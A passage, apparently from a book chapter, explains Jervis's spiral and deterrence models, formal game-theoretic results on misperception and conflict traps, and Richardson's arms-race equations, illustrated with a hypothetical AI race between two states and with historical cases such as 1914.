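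Baliga and colleagues suggest that further misattribution could sometimes stop the escalation, like a firewall. If A retaliates covertly and an innocent B can't tell who hit it, B may not respond at all. But B might instead blame E, and the conflict would then spread to two states that had no quarrel. Covert retaliation also deters only if a guilty state understands why A punished it. A guilty B could probably guess the reason from the timing, but an innocent B would have no attack of its own to connect with the damage. If an innocent B then traced the damage to A, it would have good evidence of what looked like an unprovoked attack.

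## Jervis's spiral model and the deterrence model

The models of deterrence so far assume that B attacks for gain, so A's main difficulty is punishing the right state. If B attacks out of fear, even punishment of the right state may frighten it into attacking again. Jervis (1976) contrasted these two views in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics*. He called the view that a rival acts out of fear the spiral model. He called the view that it acts for gain deterrence theory, which is now known as the deterrence model.

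### Two views of a rival

In the deterrence model, the rival wants to expand and watches for weakness. According to Domsalla's *Perception and Misperception in International Politics Precis*, the model's central claim is that danger arises when an aggressor thinks the defenders of the status quo lack strength or resolve. A concession invites further demands, so a defender has to stand firm even on small matters.

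In the spiral model, the rival mainly wants to be safe. Arming and preparing for war can then provoke one because the other side sees the preparations as menacing, according to Poast's (2021) summary of the argument in *To understand international politics, you need to "think about thinking"*.

Jervis's deterrence model is the belief that threats restrain a rival and do not frighten it into attacking. The name can be misleading because the model is narrower than deterrence theory in general, which does not assume that the rival is an expansionist who feels secure. A credible threat can deter a frightened state too.

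The fear in the spiral model comes from the security dilemma, in which many of the steps a state takes to protect itself make other states less safe. Jervis contrasts this with domestic life, where a householder can bar the windows without alarming anyone except burglars. Britain needed a large navy to protect its shipping, but that navy could also raid any coast and cut off any colony. Before the First World War, the British foreign secretary, Edward Grey, told King Edward VII that a superior German fleet would let the German army conquer Britain, while no British naval victory could bring Britain nearer to Berlin. Jervis considers Grey's argument half correct. Germany did build its fleet against Britain, but the Germans also knew that Britain could seize their colonies and trade in any quarrel.

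### How a spiral develops

A spiral can start with an act that has more than one plausible meaning. Suppose A, worried about its cluster, breaks into B's networks to look for signs of planned sabotage. B finds the intruders and can't tell whether they came to read files or to destroy them. It assumes the worst and prepares a way to disable A's cluster. A then discovers the preparations. A knows its intrusion was defensive and assumes B knows this too, so it can think of no innocent reason for B's response. It concludes that B is hostile and prepares something more destructive.

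Jervis traces the last step to two linked failures of empathy. Leaders don't see that their own arms may alarm others, and they don't see that others may arm out of fear. In 1949, for example, Secretary of State Dean Acheson told a Senate committee that the NATO treaty was aimed only at armed aggression. He and Senator Connally agreed that only a state planning an attack had reason to fear it, and Connally compared the treaty to a law against burglary. On that view, a Soviet objection was evidence of Soviet aggression.

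Spirals can also arise without this kind of blindness. Van Evera, in *Three Types of Spirals*, defines a spiral as any conflict process that reinforces itself, and complains that Jervis held back research by not spelling out the spiral's elements. In the type that Van Evera attributes to the security dilemma, a state knows that the measures protecting it also threaten others. Glaser (1997), in *The Security Dilemma Revisited*, similarly treats the security dilemma as the rational foundation of the spiral model. Two governments could understand each other's fears and still arm, because neither can be sure that fear is the other's only motive.

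### Why the same evidence fits both models

Most of what A can observe about B has an explanation under either model.

| What A observes | Deterrence model | Spiral model |
|---|---|---|
| B arms after A arms | B wants to keep the means to attack | B fears A |
| B objects to A's new defences | The defences spoil B's plans | B fears that A could now attack without risk |
| B stays quiet after a threat | The threat worked | B never meant to attack |
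| B demands more after a concession | B saw weakness | The concession left B's main fear in place |

A government that starts with either model can therefore find support for it in almost anything its rival does. The choice of model matters because the two recommend opposite policies, which course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare call carrots and sticks. Sometimes both or neither would work, but often one works and the other makes matters worse.

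Jervis uses Britain's policy towards Hitler as his example of mistaking an aggressor for a frightened state. British leaders were inclined to think that Hitler had limited and legitimate grievances, partly because of their beliefs about the causes of the First World War. Their policy was well designed to avoid an unnecessary conflict with a Germany that accepted the status quo, but with Hitler in power it helped to destroy Europe.

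Views of a rival can also become less hostile. Jervis reports that in a 1970s survey, 36 percent of American military officers thought Soviet motives were primarily defensive. Less than twenty years earlier, officers had disagreed only about whether the Soviet Union wanted to conquer the world or merely to expand.

A threat may fail even against a real aggressor, where the deterrence model is the right one. In *Deterrence and Perception* (Winter 1982–83), Jervis explains that deterrence can fail if the two sides disagree about how much the threatened punishment would hurt or how likely it is.

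### Telling offence from defence

In his 1978 article, Jervis argues that the severity of the security dilemma depends on whether attacking is easier than defending and whether others can tell offensive preparations from defensive ones. These two variables give four possible worlds.

| | Others can tell the difference | Others can't tell the difference |
|---|---|---|
| Defence is easier | The safest world: states can protect themselves without alarming others | Arms cause some alarm, but both sides can still be fairly secure |
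| Offence is easier | A peaceful state can show that it is peaceful, but aggression is tempting | The most dangerous world: even peaceful states have to prepare to attack |

A and B's situation may be close to the most dangerous world. A's backup site and hardened cooling system are plainly defensive, but its access to B's networks isn't, because the access that lets A read B's files may also let A destroy them.

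Rosato (2026), in *Competition Under the Security Dilemma*, argues that great powers are always in the dilemma and almost always compete because of it. His theory is structural realist, meaning that it explains what states do mainly by the lack of any authority above them. If he is right, the differences in the table matter little to the strongest states.

### The cutoff when both sides move at once

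The assurance game, with its first-strike advantage g, second-strike disadvantage l and mistrust μ0, turns the spiral model into an exact condition.

Suppose both sides move at once, and A expects a normal B to keep the peace. A then expects (1 − μ0) − μ0l from keeping the peace and (1 − μ0)g from attacking. Peace is at least as good when

μ0 ≤ μsim = 1/(1 + l/(1 − g)).

With g = 0.5 and l = 1, the cutoff is 1/3. If mistrust is above that, two normal sides attack each other even though both would prefer peace. If it is below that, they can keep the peace, but Acemoglu and Wolitzky point out that conflict is still a possible equilibrium, because a side that expects an attack does best to attack.

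The formula also shows why Jervis's balance of offence and defence matters. If a first strike becomes more rewarding and g rises to 0.9, the cutoff falls to 9 percent. If both sides instead keep copies of their training runs and l falls to 0.25, the cutoff rises to 67 percent. Jervis mentions American analysts who argued around 1960 that both superpowers would be safer if the Soviet Union built hardened missiles. Such missiles would have lowered the Soviet Union's l but made it harder to coerce.

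### The cutoff when one side moves first

Suppose next that B moves first and A watches its monitors before responding. The alarm is the same as in the one-suspect deterrence game, but a normal B now also prefers peace to unpunished sabotage.

If B attacks, A sees it and attacks too, so B gets 0. If B keeps the peace and a normal A retaliates after every alarm, B gets 1 only if A is normal and no false alarm occurs. Otherwise it gets −l. Peace is at least as good for B when

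(1 − π)(1 − μ0) − l[1 − (1 − π)(1 − μ0)] ≥ 0,

which rearranges to

μ0 ≤ μseq = 1/(1 + l/(1 − π(1 + l))).

After an alarm, A must decide whether to retaliate. If a normal B would have kept the peace, the probability that B attacked is μ1, A's mistrust after one alarm. A does best to hold back if μ1 is below μsim and to retaliate if μ1 is above it.

Together, these conditions give three outcomes for normal sides. In the peaceful outcome, B keeps the peace and A ignores alarms. In the escalatory outcome, B keeps the peace but A retaliates after an alarm, even though the alarm may be false. In the conflictual outcome, B attacks at once and A responds in kind. Again with g = 0.5 and l = 1, each outcome occurs in the following range of mistrust:

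| False-alarm rate (π) | Peaceful | Escalatory | Conflictual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Below 0.5% | 0.5% to 49.5% | Above 49.5% |
| 5% | Below 2.4% | 2.4% to 47.4% | Above 47.4% |
| 20% | Below 9.1% | 9.1% to 37.5% | Above 37.5% |

Moving in turn makes peace easier to start in all three rows, because the cutoff for outright conflict is above the 33 percent that applies when both move at once. B can show that it is peaceful, and A will probably see it. The size of the first-strike advantage no longer affects B's decision, since A always answers a real attack. Acemoglu and Wolitzky show that the benefit of moving in turn disappears once π exceeds g/(1 + l), which is 25 percent here, because B then has too much reason to fear that A will misread a peaceful move.

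### Why moderately good evidence can be worst

Better monitors shrink the peaceful range in the table because they make an alarm more convincing. Here is the effect on a peaceful B that faces a normal A when mistrust is 5 percent.

| False-alarm rate | A's belief that B attacked, after an alarm | A's response to an alarm | Chance that A attacks a peaceful B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 84% | Retaliates | 1% |
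| 5% | 51% | Retaliates | 5% |
| 10% | 34% | Retaliates | 10% |
| 15% | 26% | Holds back | 0% |
| 30% | 15% | Holds back | 0% |

The danger is greatest when monitors are of middling quality, because A trusts an alarm just enough to retaliate and false alarms are still common. Very good monitors seldom produce false alarms about B, and A doesn't act on alarms from very poor ones. Acemoglu and Wolitzky note that Fearon (2020) also emphasises that "so-so" signals are worst.

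But the 10 percent monitors are worst for peace and for an innocent B, and A itself does slightly better with them than with the 15 percent monitors. When A ignores every alarm, it leaves itself open to a bad B, and that loss offsets what it gains by not attacking a normal one. A therefore has no strong reason of its own to avoid the most dangerous monitors.

### How many conflicts are tragic

Kydd formalised the spiral model in work published in 1997 and 2005. Acemoglu and Wolitzky quote him as saying that "tragic spirals", conflicts between two states that both want only security, are "likely to be a small proportion of observed conflicts", especially as information improves.

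The sequential game shows why information matters, although in Kydd's model states receive signals about each other's type and then move simultaneously. Suppose 5 percent of states are bad and everyone knows this rate. About 9.8 percent of pairs then include at least one bad state, and these pairs fight regardless of the evidence. If the false-alarm rate is 10 percent, another 9 percent of pairs fight even though both states are normal, and these tragic conflicts make up 48 percent of the total. If the false-alarm rate is 1 percent, they make up about 8 percent.

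This argument assumes that states fear each other about as much as they should. Jervis thought their errors were often systematic and psychological, and such errors change the result. If 5 percent of states are bad but every state believes the figure is 50 percent, all pairs fight in the example with the 1 percent false-alarm rate, and 90 percent of those conflicts are tragic. Kydd's conclusion doesn't refute Jervis, because it leaves out the exaggerated fear that Jervis was trying to explain. Acemoglu and Wolitzky object separately that in repeated play, tragic conflict can stay common even when misperceptions become extremely rare.

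### When reassurance works

A normal B would like to prove that it is normal. A promise proves little, since a bad B could make the same one, and even a gesture that reduces B's payoff may not prove much. Suppose the gesture reduces it by k and persuades A to keep the peace. A normal B that would otherwise face mutual conflict gains 1 − k, while a bad B that gets 1.5 from attacking a trusting A gains 1.5 − k. Because a bad B gains more from being trusted, it will make any such gesture that a normal B would make.

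A gesture can therefore show which type a state is only if an aggressor loses more by making it than a peaceful state does. Giving up offensive weapons may meet this condition, because it takes away the aggressor's chance to attack. Glaser therefore argues that the prospects for cooperation depend on Jervis's two variables. When others can tell defensive arms from offensive ones and defence is effective, a state that only wants security can buy defensive arms and both stay safe and show its motives. When the two kinds of arms look alike, or only an offensive force can protect the state, restraint either fails to convince others or puts the state at risk.

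Montgomery (2006), in *Breaking out of the Security Dilemma*, is less hopeful. If defence has the advantage, aggressive states will choose defensive arms too, so choosing them reveals little about a state's motives. A peaceful state then has to make large concessions to distinguish itself from an aggressive one. He concludes that states can reveal their motives safely only if offence and defence are distinguishable and neither has the advantage. His cases include the Anglo-German naval race and the arms policies of Khrushchev and Gorbachev.

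Jervis suggests two ways to limit the harm from a mistake. Inspections give warning of a rival's preparations, and dividing a large bargain into small steps limits what either side can lose at each step. For example, if A and B shut down their sabotage units one at a time, neither would have to trust the other with everything at once. But inspections can't guarantee that a peaceful government will stay peaceful, because no government can bind its successors.

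### The outbreak of war in 1914

Jervis and later writers use the First World War as the standard example of a spiral. Grey argued in 1925 that each side had read the other's arms purchases before 1914 as hostile, and that this intensified the arms race and hardened the alliances. Many historians have since described a war that no leader truly wanted. In *The Sleepwalkers* (2012), Clark portrays governments that stumbled into war without grasping how dangerous their decisions were.

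An offensive war plan is weak evidence of aggressive aims, because geography can make one almost necessary. Germany had powerful enemies on both sides and couldn't hold off France and Russia together. Jervis argues that even a Germany satisfied with the status quo would almost have been forced to adopt something like the Schlieffen Plan, which called for defeating one enemy quickly before turning on the other.

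The German historian Fritz Fischer's account of the crisis is much closer to the deterrence model. In *Germany's Aims in the First World War*, first published in German in 1961, he argued that German leaders knowingly risked a general war in pursuit of power in Europe and beyond. He relied partly on the September Programme, a list of territorial and economic demands drawn up for the German chancellor in 1914. Critics replied that the list dates from after the fighting began and may be better evidence of Germany's war aims than of its reasons for going to war. Fischer later drew attention to a December 1912 meeting at which Moltke, the chief of the German general staff, called war unavoidable and said "the sooner the better".

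Moltke's remark fits both models. It sounds aggressive, but Moltke also feared that Russia's growing army would soon make Germany's position hopeless. The one-round game leaves out this fear because its players worry only about an immediate attack. A state that expects to be weaker later may attack a rival even if it believes the rival is peaceful today.

Political scientists have also disagreed about the role of military beliefs. Van Evera blamed the First World War on a "cult of the offensive", meaning that governments greatly overrated the advantages of attacking. In the model's terms, they believed that g and l were higher than they were, which lowers the level of mistrust that peace can survive. Sagan replied that offensive plans also served real alliance commitments. If Germany had only defended its own borders, for example, Russia could have concentrated its forces against Austria-Hungary.

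Mistaken optimism may have mattered as much as fear. According to Wikisum's *Jervis war and misperception*, a set of notes on a later Jervis article, all the participants expected a short war and a good result. A state with those expectations does not need to fear its rival as much to choose war.

The July crisis is a poor example of a spiral between states that wanted only security. Austria-Hungary wanted a war with Serbia, and Germany promised its support knowing that Russia might intervene. Fear and offensive war plans do more to explain how quickly that local war spread to the rest of Europe.

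## Misperceptions that the other side cannot see

The one-round game ends once A responds to an alarm. In a longer rivalry, B has to interpret that response, and its conclusion depends on whether it knows about the alarm. Acemoglu and Wolitzky study this by repeating the game in which one side moves first and the other watches its monitors.

B moves first in odd rounds and A in even ones. As before, a side can get a false alarm but never misses an attack. Each side is permanently normal or bad, and a normal side cares only about its payoff in the current round. The rounds are connected only through what each side learns about its rival.

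In an example with l = 1, g = 0.5, mistrust of 10 percent and a false-alarm rate of 5 percent, the cutoffs from the one-round game still apply. A normal side opens peacefully if the probability that its rival is bad is below μseq (47 percent), and ignores an alarm if the probability of a real attack is below μsim (33 percent).

Suppose both sides are normal. In round 1, B leaves A's cluster alone, but a hardware fault sets off A's alarm. A's suspicion, meaning the probability it assigns to B being bad, rises from 10 to 69 percent, and A retaliates. The table shows what happens next in two cases, one where both sides saw the alarm and one where only A did.

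| Round | First mover | Both saw the alarm | Only A saw the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | A | A attacks. B knows why, and its suspicion stays at 10% | A attacks. B doesn't know why, and its suspicion rises to 53% |
| 3 | B | B keeps the peace. A probably sees this and learns that B is normal | B attacks. A's suspicion stays at 69% |
| 4 | A | A keeps the peace. B probably learns that A is normal | A attacks. B's suspicion rises to 68% |
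| Later | Both in turn | Peace | Attacks in every round |

### When both sides see the alarm

A opens round 2 with an attack because its suspicion is above 47 percent. B knows that a normal A would attack after such an alarm and that a bad A would attack anyway, so B learns nothing from the attack about whether A is normal or bad. B responds to the attack but opens round 3 peacefully.

A then has a 95 percent chance of seeing no alarm. Seeing none proves that B is normal, because a bad B always attacks and A never misses an attack. If A sees another false alarm in round 3, B tries again in round 5, and so on. Acemoglu and Wolitzky prove that two normal sides eventually reach lasting peace with probability 1.

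B can eventually stop excusing A. Once both sides have seen B keep the peace without an alarm, a normal A would stop attacking, so if B then sees another attack, its suspicion rises to 69 percent.

### When only the victim sees the alarm

If A keeps the alarm secret, B has three explanations for what it sees in round 2. A may be bad (a probability of 10 percent), A may be normal and have had a false alarm in round 1 (4.5 percent), or A may have kept the peace and B's own monitors may be wrong (4.3 percent). B's suspicion that A is bad is therefore 10/(10 + 4.5 + 4.3), or 53 percent, and B opens round 3 with an attack.

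A expected even a normal B to answer the attack in round 2, so B's attack doesn't change A's mind, and A attacks again in round 4. B grows more suspicious, because if its monitors had been wrong in round 2, A would probably have looked peaceful this time. From then on the two are in a conflict trap, in which each side attacks and neither learns anything more, because a normal rival would behave exactly like a bad one.

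At these values, only an error in round 1 traps a pair permanently. If round 1 passes without an alarm, A is certain that B is normal. If B's monitors then err in round 2, A will keep opening peacefully until B notices. So 5 percent of normal pairs fight forever, and the rest reach lasting peace.

The trap also depends on a small difference in mistrust. If mistrust were 7 percent instead of 10, B's suspicion after round 2 would be 44 percent, which is below the cutoff, so B would open round 3 peacefully.

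Acemoglu and Wolitzky think private misperceptions are the more realistic case, since a government can rarely tell how its rival has read a border skirmish or a military budget. Their example is Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan as Speaker of the US House, which most Americans saw as consistent with the status quo and China saw as a major escalation.

*War Signals* (Rohner, Thoenig and Zilibotti, 2013) describes a related "war trap" between two ethnic groups that trade with each other. The first group can start a war, and the second doesn't know how inclined the first is to cooperate. An accidental war, perhaps started by a belligerent minority, lowers the second group's trust and so reduces trade. Once there is little trade left to lose, even a cooperative group may find war worthwhile, and the second group then learns nothing from further wars about how cooperative the first group is. Peacekeeping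 forces have no lasting effect in this model unless trade recovers.

Rohner and colleagues also show that civil wars tend to recur. In data on 174 countries from 1949 to 2008, a country with a civil war in one five-year period was 36 percentage points more likely to have one in the next, or 30 points after controls for income, ethnic divisions and other factors. A trap would produce this pattern, but so would other mechanisms, such as the cheap weapons that a war leaves behind.

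### When the sides forget how the conflict began

Most conflicts end, which the trap can't explain. *Cycles of Conflict* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2014) attributes these endings to short memory. Each decision-maker in the model holds office briefly and knows the date and the latest signal, but not who started the conflict or when. Acemoglu and Wolitzky defend this assumption by pointing out that rivals have history books and still disagree about who started their conflict.

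In the example, a false alarm in round 1 again leads A to attack in round 2 and B to attack in round 3. In round 4, A's new leaders know only that B seems to have attacked in round 3. A false alarm in any of the three earlier rounds could have started the conflict, and the probability of at least one false alarm in those rounds is 14 percent.

| Rounds in which an error could have started the conflict | Suspicion of a side that sees conflict | Its next opening move |
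|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69% | Attack |
| 2 | 53% | Attack |
| 3 | 44% | Peace |

A therefore opens round 4 peacefully, even though nothing about B has changed. The same reasoning applies in rounds 7, 10 and so on, so two normal sides repeatedly fall into conflict by accident and try peace every third round. A leader with a full record would know that the alarm went off in round 1 and would still be 69 percent suspicious.

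Forgetting ends every conflict between normal sides, but they spend more time in conflict on average than they would with full records. A normal pair with short memory spends 9.7 percent of rounds in conflict. With full records, 5 percent of pairs fight forever and the rest eventually stop, so the long-run average is 5 percent of rounds.

Colombia's Liberals and Conservatives fought seven civil wars between 1851 and 1902, then kept the peace for about four decades. After the murder of the Liberal leader Jorge Eliécer Gaitán in 1948, Conservatives read the riots in Bogotá as a Liberal move against them, and a much larger war followed, ending with a power-sharing agreement in 1957. Acemoglu and Wolitzky find it telling that hard-liners such as the Conservative Laureano Gómez led the way to this agreement, because in their model sides try peace without becoming any gentler. But sharing power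 also changed what each party stood to lose, which the model leaves out. Acemoglu and Wolitzky accept that only serious empirical work can show whether their mechanism explains real cycles.

### Why rarer errors don't end the conflict

Better monitors make false alarms rarer, but they also make each alarm more convincing, so a side takes longer to conclude that the conflict may have been an accident. The table shows the effect on normal pairs with mistrust of 10 percent.

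| False-alarm rate | Chance of conflict in the one-round game | Short memory: the sides try peace every | Short memory: share of rounds in conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 3 rounds | 9.7% |
| 1% | 1% | 12 rounds | 6.3% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 118 rounds | 5.7% |

As the error rate falls to zero, the share of time that normal sides spend in conflict also falls to zero in the one-round game, but with short memory it levels off at about 5.7 percent. When errors are very rare, μseq is close to 50 percent, so a side tries peace once an accident is as likely an explanation for the conflict as a bad rival. If 10 percent of rivals are bad, this happens when the chance of at least one accident since the last attempt reaches about 11 percent. The sides wait until then whether it takes 12 rounds or 118, so about one cycle in nine contains an accident. The conflict that follows takes up roughly half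 of that cycle on average.

Reducing mistrust does reduce conflict. If only 1 percent of rivals are bad, a 1 percent chance of an accident is enough for a side to try peace, and the share of time in conflict falls towards 0.5 percent as errors become rare. If 30 percent are bad, that share levels off at 23 percent. Acemoglu and Wolitzky therefore expect an international organisation to achieve little if it only reduces misperceptions, and much more if it also reduces mistrust.

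This result is the basis of their objection to Kydd, who expected tragic conflicts between normal sides to be rare. If 10 percent of states are bad, cutting the false-alarm rate from 5 to 1 percent lowers the tragic share of conflicts from 18 to 4 percent in the one-round game. With short memory, the same cut lowers the share only from 29 to 21 percent, and it never goes below 19 percent.

This objection to Kydd depends on short memory as well as repetition. With full records, the share of normal pairs that fall into a permanent trap equals the false-alarm rate, so tragic conflict becomes rare as information improves, as Kydd expected.

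Rarer errors also help in a short rivalry that starts in peace, because the rivalry may end before the first error occurs. Over the first 20 rounds, normal sides with short memory spend 5.5 percent of their time in conflict when the false-alarm rate is 1 percent, but only 1 percent of their time when the rate is 0.1 percent.

Vulnerability affects how long a conflict lasts. With the original 5 percent false-alarm rate, raising l from 1 to 2 makes the sides try peace every sixth round instead of every third. If A and B both keep copies of their training runs and l falls to 0.25, a single false alarm no longer makes A open the next round with an attack.

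### How much the assumptions matter

The assumption that players are short-sighted contributes the most to keeping them in the trap. Suppose A is in the trap, with its suspicion at 69 percent, and opens one round peacefully. There is a 29 percent chance that B is normal, sees no alarm and returns to peace. A's expected payoff in that round is −0.41, compared with 0 for attacking. If peace then lasts and is worth 1 a round, the attempt is worthwhile for any discount factor above about 0.58. A patient government would probably try it. But if A loses 5 instead of 1 when it is sabotaged while peaceful, the discount factor has to be above 0.92, which is hard to meet in a short AI race.

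Patience would also change B's behaviour, since a bad B might keep the peace for a while to lull A before attacking. The model rules this out by assuming that bad types attack in every round.

Acemoglu and Wolitzky suggest that a leader could break a trap by looking further ahead than others, or by acting in a way that is hard to misread. Their example is Nelson Mandela at the 1995 Rugby World Cup. He wore the South African team's jersey, which people had associated with the apartheid regime, and presented the trophy to its Afrikaner captain. States that compete in secret can make fewer gestures of this kind.

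The model also assumes that nobody misses an attack. *Cycles of Distrust* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2012) relaxes this assumption for the short-memory version. If monitors miss 10 percent of attacks and raise false alarms in 5 percent of peaceful rounds, a side's suspicion still falls to about 23 percent during a long conflict, which is low enough for it to try peace. If the false-alarm rate is 1 percent instead, suspicion never falls below 52 percent, so neither side deliberately tries peace and a conflict lasts until one of them misses an attack. When both sides keep full records, missed attacks also make a quiet round weaker proof of good character.

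Governments change, so fixed types describe them poorly. If types can change, an old alarm is weaker evidence about the present rival. Acemoglu and Wolitzky say changing types would only add a second reason for cycles. Rohner and colleagues also find that war cycles can arise in their model when a group's willingness to cooperate shifts over time. A long conflict that could end after a change of government is therefore more plausible than a permanent trap.

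The cycles are regular only because both sides know the date. In a version of the 2014 model without known dates, a side that sees conflict tries peace at random. With the example's numbers, it does so 37 percent of the time, and normal pairs spend 12 percent of rounds in conflict. The share of rounds in conflict again stays well above zero as errors become rare.

### What sharing the evidence changes

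If A showed B its alarm through a channel that both trusted, the private signal would become public. A would still retaliate in round 1, because its suspicion would be 69 percent. But B's suspicion would stay at 10 percent instead of rising to 53 percent, and the conflict would probably end in round 3.

B knows the alarm was false because B did nothing. But B must believe that A really received the alarm, and a bad A could invent one to excuse an attack. If B expects every bad A to do so, an unverified claim makes matters worse. B's suspicion rises to 69 percent instead of 53, because the claim rules out the possibility that B's own monitors were wrong about the attack.

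A may also have reasons to keep its evidence secret. Acemoglu and Wolitzky point out that a state that reveals its weapons becomes more vulnerable if war breaks out. Coe and Vaynman (2020) use this argument to explain why arms control failed to prevent the Iraq War. Forensic evidence could similarly show B where A's sensors are and which of B's networks A has entered. If A withholds the sensitive parts, B has to judge whether A has shown it enough, and can misjudge that too.

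A mediator could vouch for the evidence, but one that only wants peace would call every alarm false, so neither side would learn anything from it. Acemoglu and Wolitzky cite work by Kydd and others in which a mediator can be more useful if it is somewhat biased towards one side and willing to tolerate an occasional conflict. With sensors that neither side controls and that report to both at the same moment, the two sides wouldn't have to rely on anyone's word, but A would have to let the sensors into its most secret facilities.

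## Reply size and runaway growth

In most of the games so far, a side either attacks or holds back, so a conflict can last forever without becoming more destructive. Governments also choose how hard to hit. If B's spies set A's training back a week, A can answer with an operation that sets B's back a day, a week or a month. The reaction coefficient is the size of a reply divided by the size of the act it answers. It largely determines whether such an exchange fades or grows.

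### Richardson's equations

Lewis Fry Richardson, a Quaker physicist, began to describe the causes of war in equations while he served with an ambulance unit in the First World War. His arms-race model, whose later history Smith (2020) traces in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, follows two quantities over time. Let x be A's level of arms and y be B's. For the AI rivals, these could be what each spends on sabotage. Then

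dx/dt = k₁y − a₁x + h₁

dy/dt = k₂x − a₂y + h₂

where dx/dt is the speed at which A's level is changing. (Richardson used g and l for two of these constants, but those letters already have other meanings here.)

The term k₁y is A's reaction to B, so A arms faster the more arms B has. The term −a₁x is restraint, which Richardson attributed to the fatigue and expense of maintaining defences. The constant h₁ is A's grievance against B, which is positive if A is dissatisfied and negative if it is content. In B's equation, k₂, a₂ and h₂ play the same roles.

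The levels stop changing when both right-hand sides are zero. If both sides have a = 0.5 per year, k = 0.4 per year and h = 1, each settles at 10. To see whether they would return there after a disturbance, let X and Y be the distances from the resting levels. The grievances then drop out:

dX/dt = k₁Y − a₁X and dY/dt = k₂X − a₂Y.

Suppose both distances grow at the same rate λ, so that dX/dt = λX and dY/dt = λY. Then (λ + a₁)X = k₁Y and (λ + a₂)Y = k₂X. Multiplying these two equations and cancelling XY gives

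(λ + a₁)(λ + a₂) = k₁k₂.

When λ is zero the left side equals a₁a₂, and it rises as λ rises. If a₁a₂ is smaller than k₁k₂, some positive λ solves the equation, and the disturbance grows. If a₁a₂ is larger, both solutions are negative and the disturbance dies away. The arms race is therefore stable when

a₁a₂ > k₁k₂,

which means that the product of the two restraint terms exceeds the product of the two reaction terms.

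Because only the products matter, a calm B can make up for a nervous A. Resting levels also rise steeply near the limit. In the example, raising k from 0.4 to 0.49 moves each side's resting level from 10 to 100, and at k = 0.6 arms grow without limit, eventually by about 10 percent a year. A third state makes stability harder to achieve. Smith notes that each pair among three countries can be stable while the three together are not. With a = 0.5 and k = 0.3, for example, any two are well inside the limit, but each of the three reacts to two rivals, and 0.3 + 0.3 is more than 0.5.

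Grievances don't affect stability, but they help determine which way an unstable pair moves. Suppose k is 0.6 and both sides are content, with h = −1. The equilibrium is again at 10 each, but now it is a tipping point. If both start slightly above it, they escalate faster and faster, although neither has any aggressive intent. According to Florida State University's *Richardsonian Models of War Psychology*, Richardson thought that much of what people blame as aggressive intentions is "really only defensiveness", which corresponds to k rather than h.

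Richardson believed that Europe had crossed such a tipping point in 1909. He added up the defence budgets of France, Russia, Germany and Austria-Hungary and estimated that goodwill between the two alliances would have offset about £195 million of spending. The actual total was £199 million in 1909 and £289 million in 1913, and the excess over £195 million roughly doubled every year. The fit is very close, but it is based on four yearly changes, and Richardson derived the £195 million from the same data. Smith adds that spending can grow exponentially for purely domestic reasons, such as pressure from an arms industry, and that later studies found only limited evidence of stable equations of this type.

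### Alternating replies

Sabotage is easier to picture as a series of separate acts. Suppose A's monitors report an attack of size 1 that never happened, and each reply is ρ times the size of the act before it. The acts have sizes 1, ρ, ρ², ρ³ and so on. If ρ is below 1, they add up to

1/(1 − ρ),

which is 10 when ρ = 0.9. One unit of that total is the imaginary attack, and the other nine are real. At ρ = 1.1 the series never settles, and the replies double about every seven moves.

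| Reaction coefficient (ρ) | Total hostility after an incident of size 1 | Moves until a reply is below a tenth of the incident |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 11 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 22 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 45 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 230 |
| 1 | No limit | Never |
| 1.1 | No limit | Never; replies double every 7 moves |

Tit-for-tat is the case ρ = 1, where retaliation for an error continues forever at the same strength. Generous tit-for-tat at q = 1/3 has an average coefficient of 2/3, which gives the same three attacks per error as before.

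If the two sides have different coefficients, the exchange dies out as long as the product of the two is below 1. A could answer every act with one 20 percent larger, and the exchange would still die out if B always answered with one 20 percent smaller. But the product would be 0.96, which is close enough to 1 that an accident of size 1 by B would lead to total hostility of 55.

In *A critique of the Richardson equations*, Beckmann, Gattke and colleagues (2017) reach a similar condition by changing Richardson's model so that each side reacts to increases in its rival's hostility rather than to its level. Stability then no longer depends on the restraint terms. The system is stable if both sides answer an escalation with a smaller one, and a mild side can again compensate for an aggressive one.

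### How errors of size enter

Suppose A and B both mean to answer each attack with one 0.9 times as large, but each perceives attacks as 20 percent larger than they are. Their true coefficient is 0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08, so their replies double every nine moves, though both governments could sincerely say they had always shown restraint. If only A has this bias, the exchange dies out, but an accident of size 1 by B leads to total hostility of 74, compared with 10 if neither side were biased.

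Unbiased errors matter too. Let random shocks, such as false alarms and clumsy operations, add to or subtract from each act, independently of one another and with variance σ². Each act carries over ρ times the deviation of the previous one, so a fraction ρ² of the old variance survives and the new shock adds σ². In the long run the variance V satisfies V = ρ²V + σ², which gives

V = σ²/(1 − ρ²).

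At ρ = 0.9, the variance of hostility is 5.3 times that of the shocks, and at 0.99 it is 50 times. Rivals close to the limit would therefore have frequent crises even if neither was biased and every crisis eventually faded.

Errors in judging an act may also grow with its size. If each side intends to reply at 0.9 times the attack it perceives, but is equally likely to overestimate or underestimate each attack by half, each reply is either 1.35 or 0.45 times the previous act. Most incidents fade quickly, because one underestimate more than cancels two overestimates. But about one incident in 32 begins with five overestimates in a row, which makes the fifth reply 4.5 times the size of the original act. A long record of incidents that faded would therefore be weak evidence that the next one will fade too.

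### Slow reactions

Delay can destabilise even a pair that meets Richardson's condition. In *Stability analysis of Richardson models with delay for confrontation between two countries*, Faria and Martynyuk (2026) model each side as responding to both sides' earlier arms levels. When both sides have the same coefficients, their limit on the delay reduces to π/(2(a + k)). With a = 0.5 and k = 0.4 per year, that is about 21 months. If the delay is longer, the two sides overshoot in turn, one arming heavily while the other cuts back, and the swings grow. Faria and Martynyuk also found that the limit in an earlier analysis by Hill was three times too long.

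They conclude that beyond a certain reaction time, peace is impossible even if both sides want it. This does not hold in general, because it assumes that each side's restraint is as slow as its reaction to its rival. If A knows its own spending at once and only learns about B's late, then a₁a₂ > k₁k₂ guarantees stability however long the delay.

### Do people return more than they receive?

*Two Eyes for an Eye* (Shergill, Bays and colleagues, 2003) tested whether people who try to match a push return a stronger one. In six pairs of volunteers, each person could press on the other's left index finger through a lever that measured force. A motor started each exchange with a light push of 0.25 newtons, roughly the weight of a 25-gram object. The two then took turns pressing for three seconds each. The experimenters told each person to apply the same force they had just felt, and neither knew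 the other's instructions.

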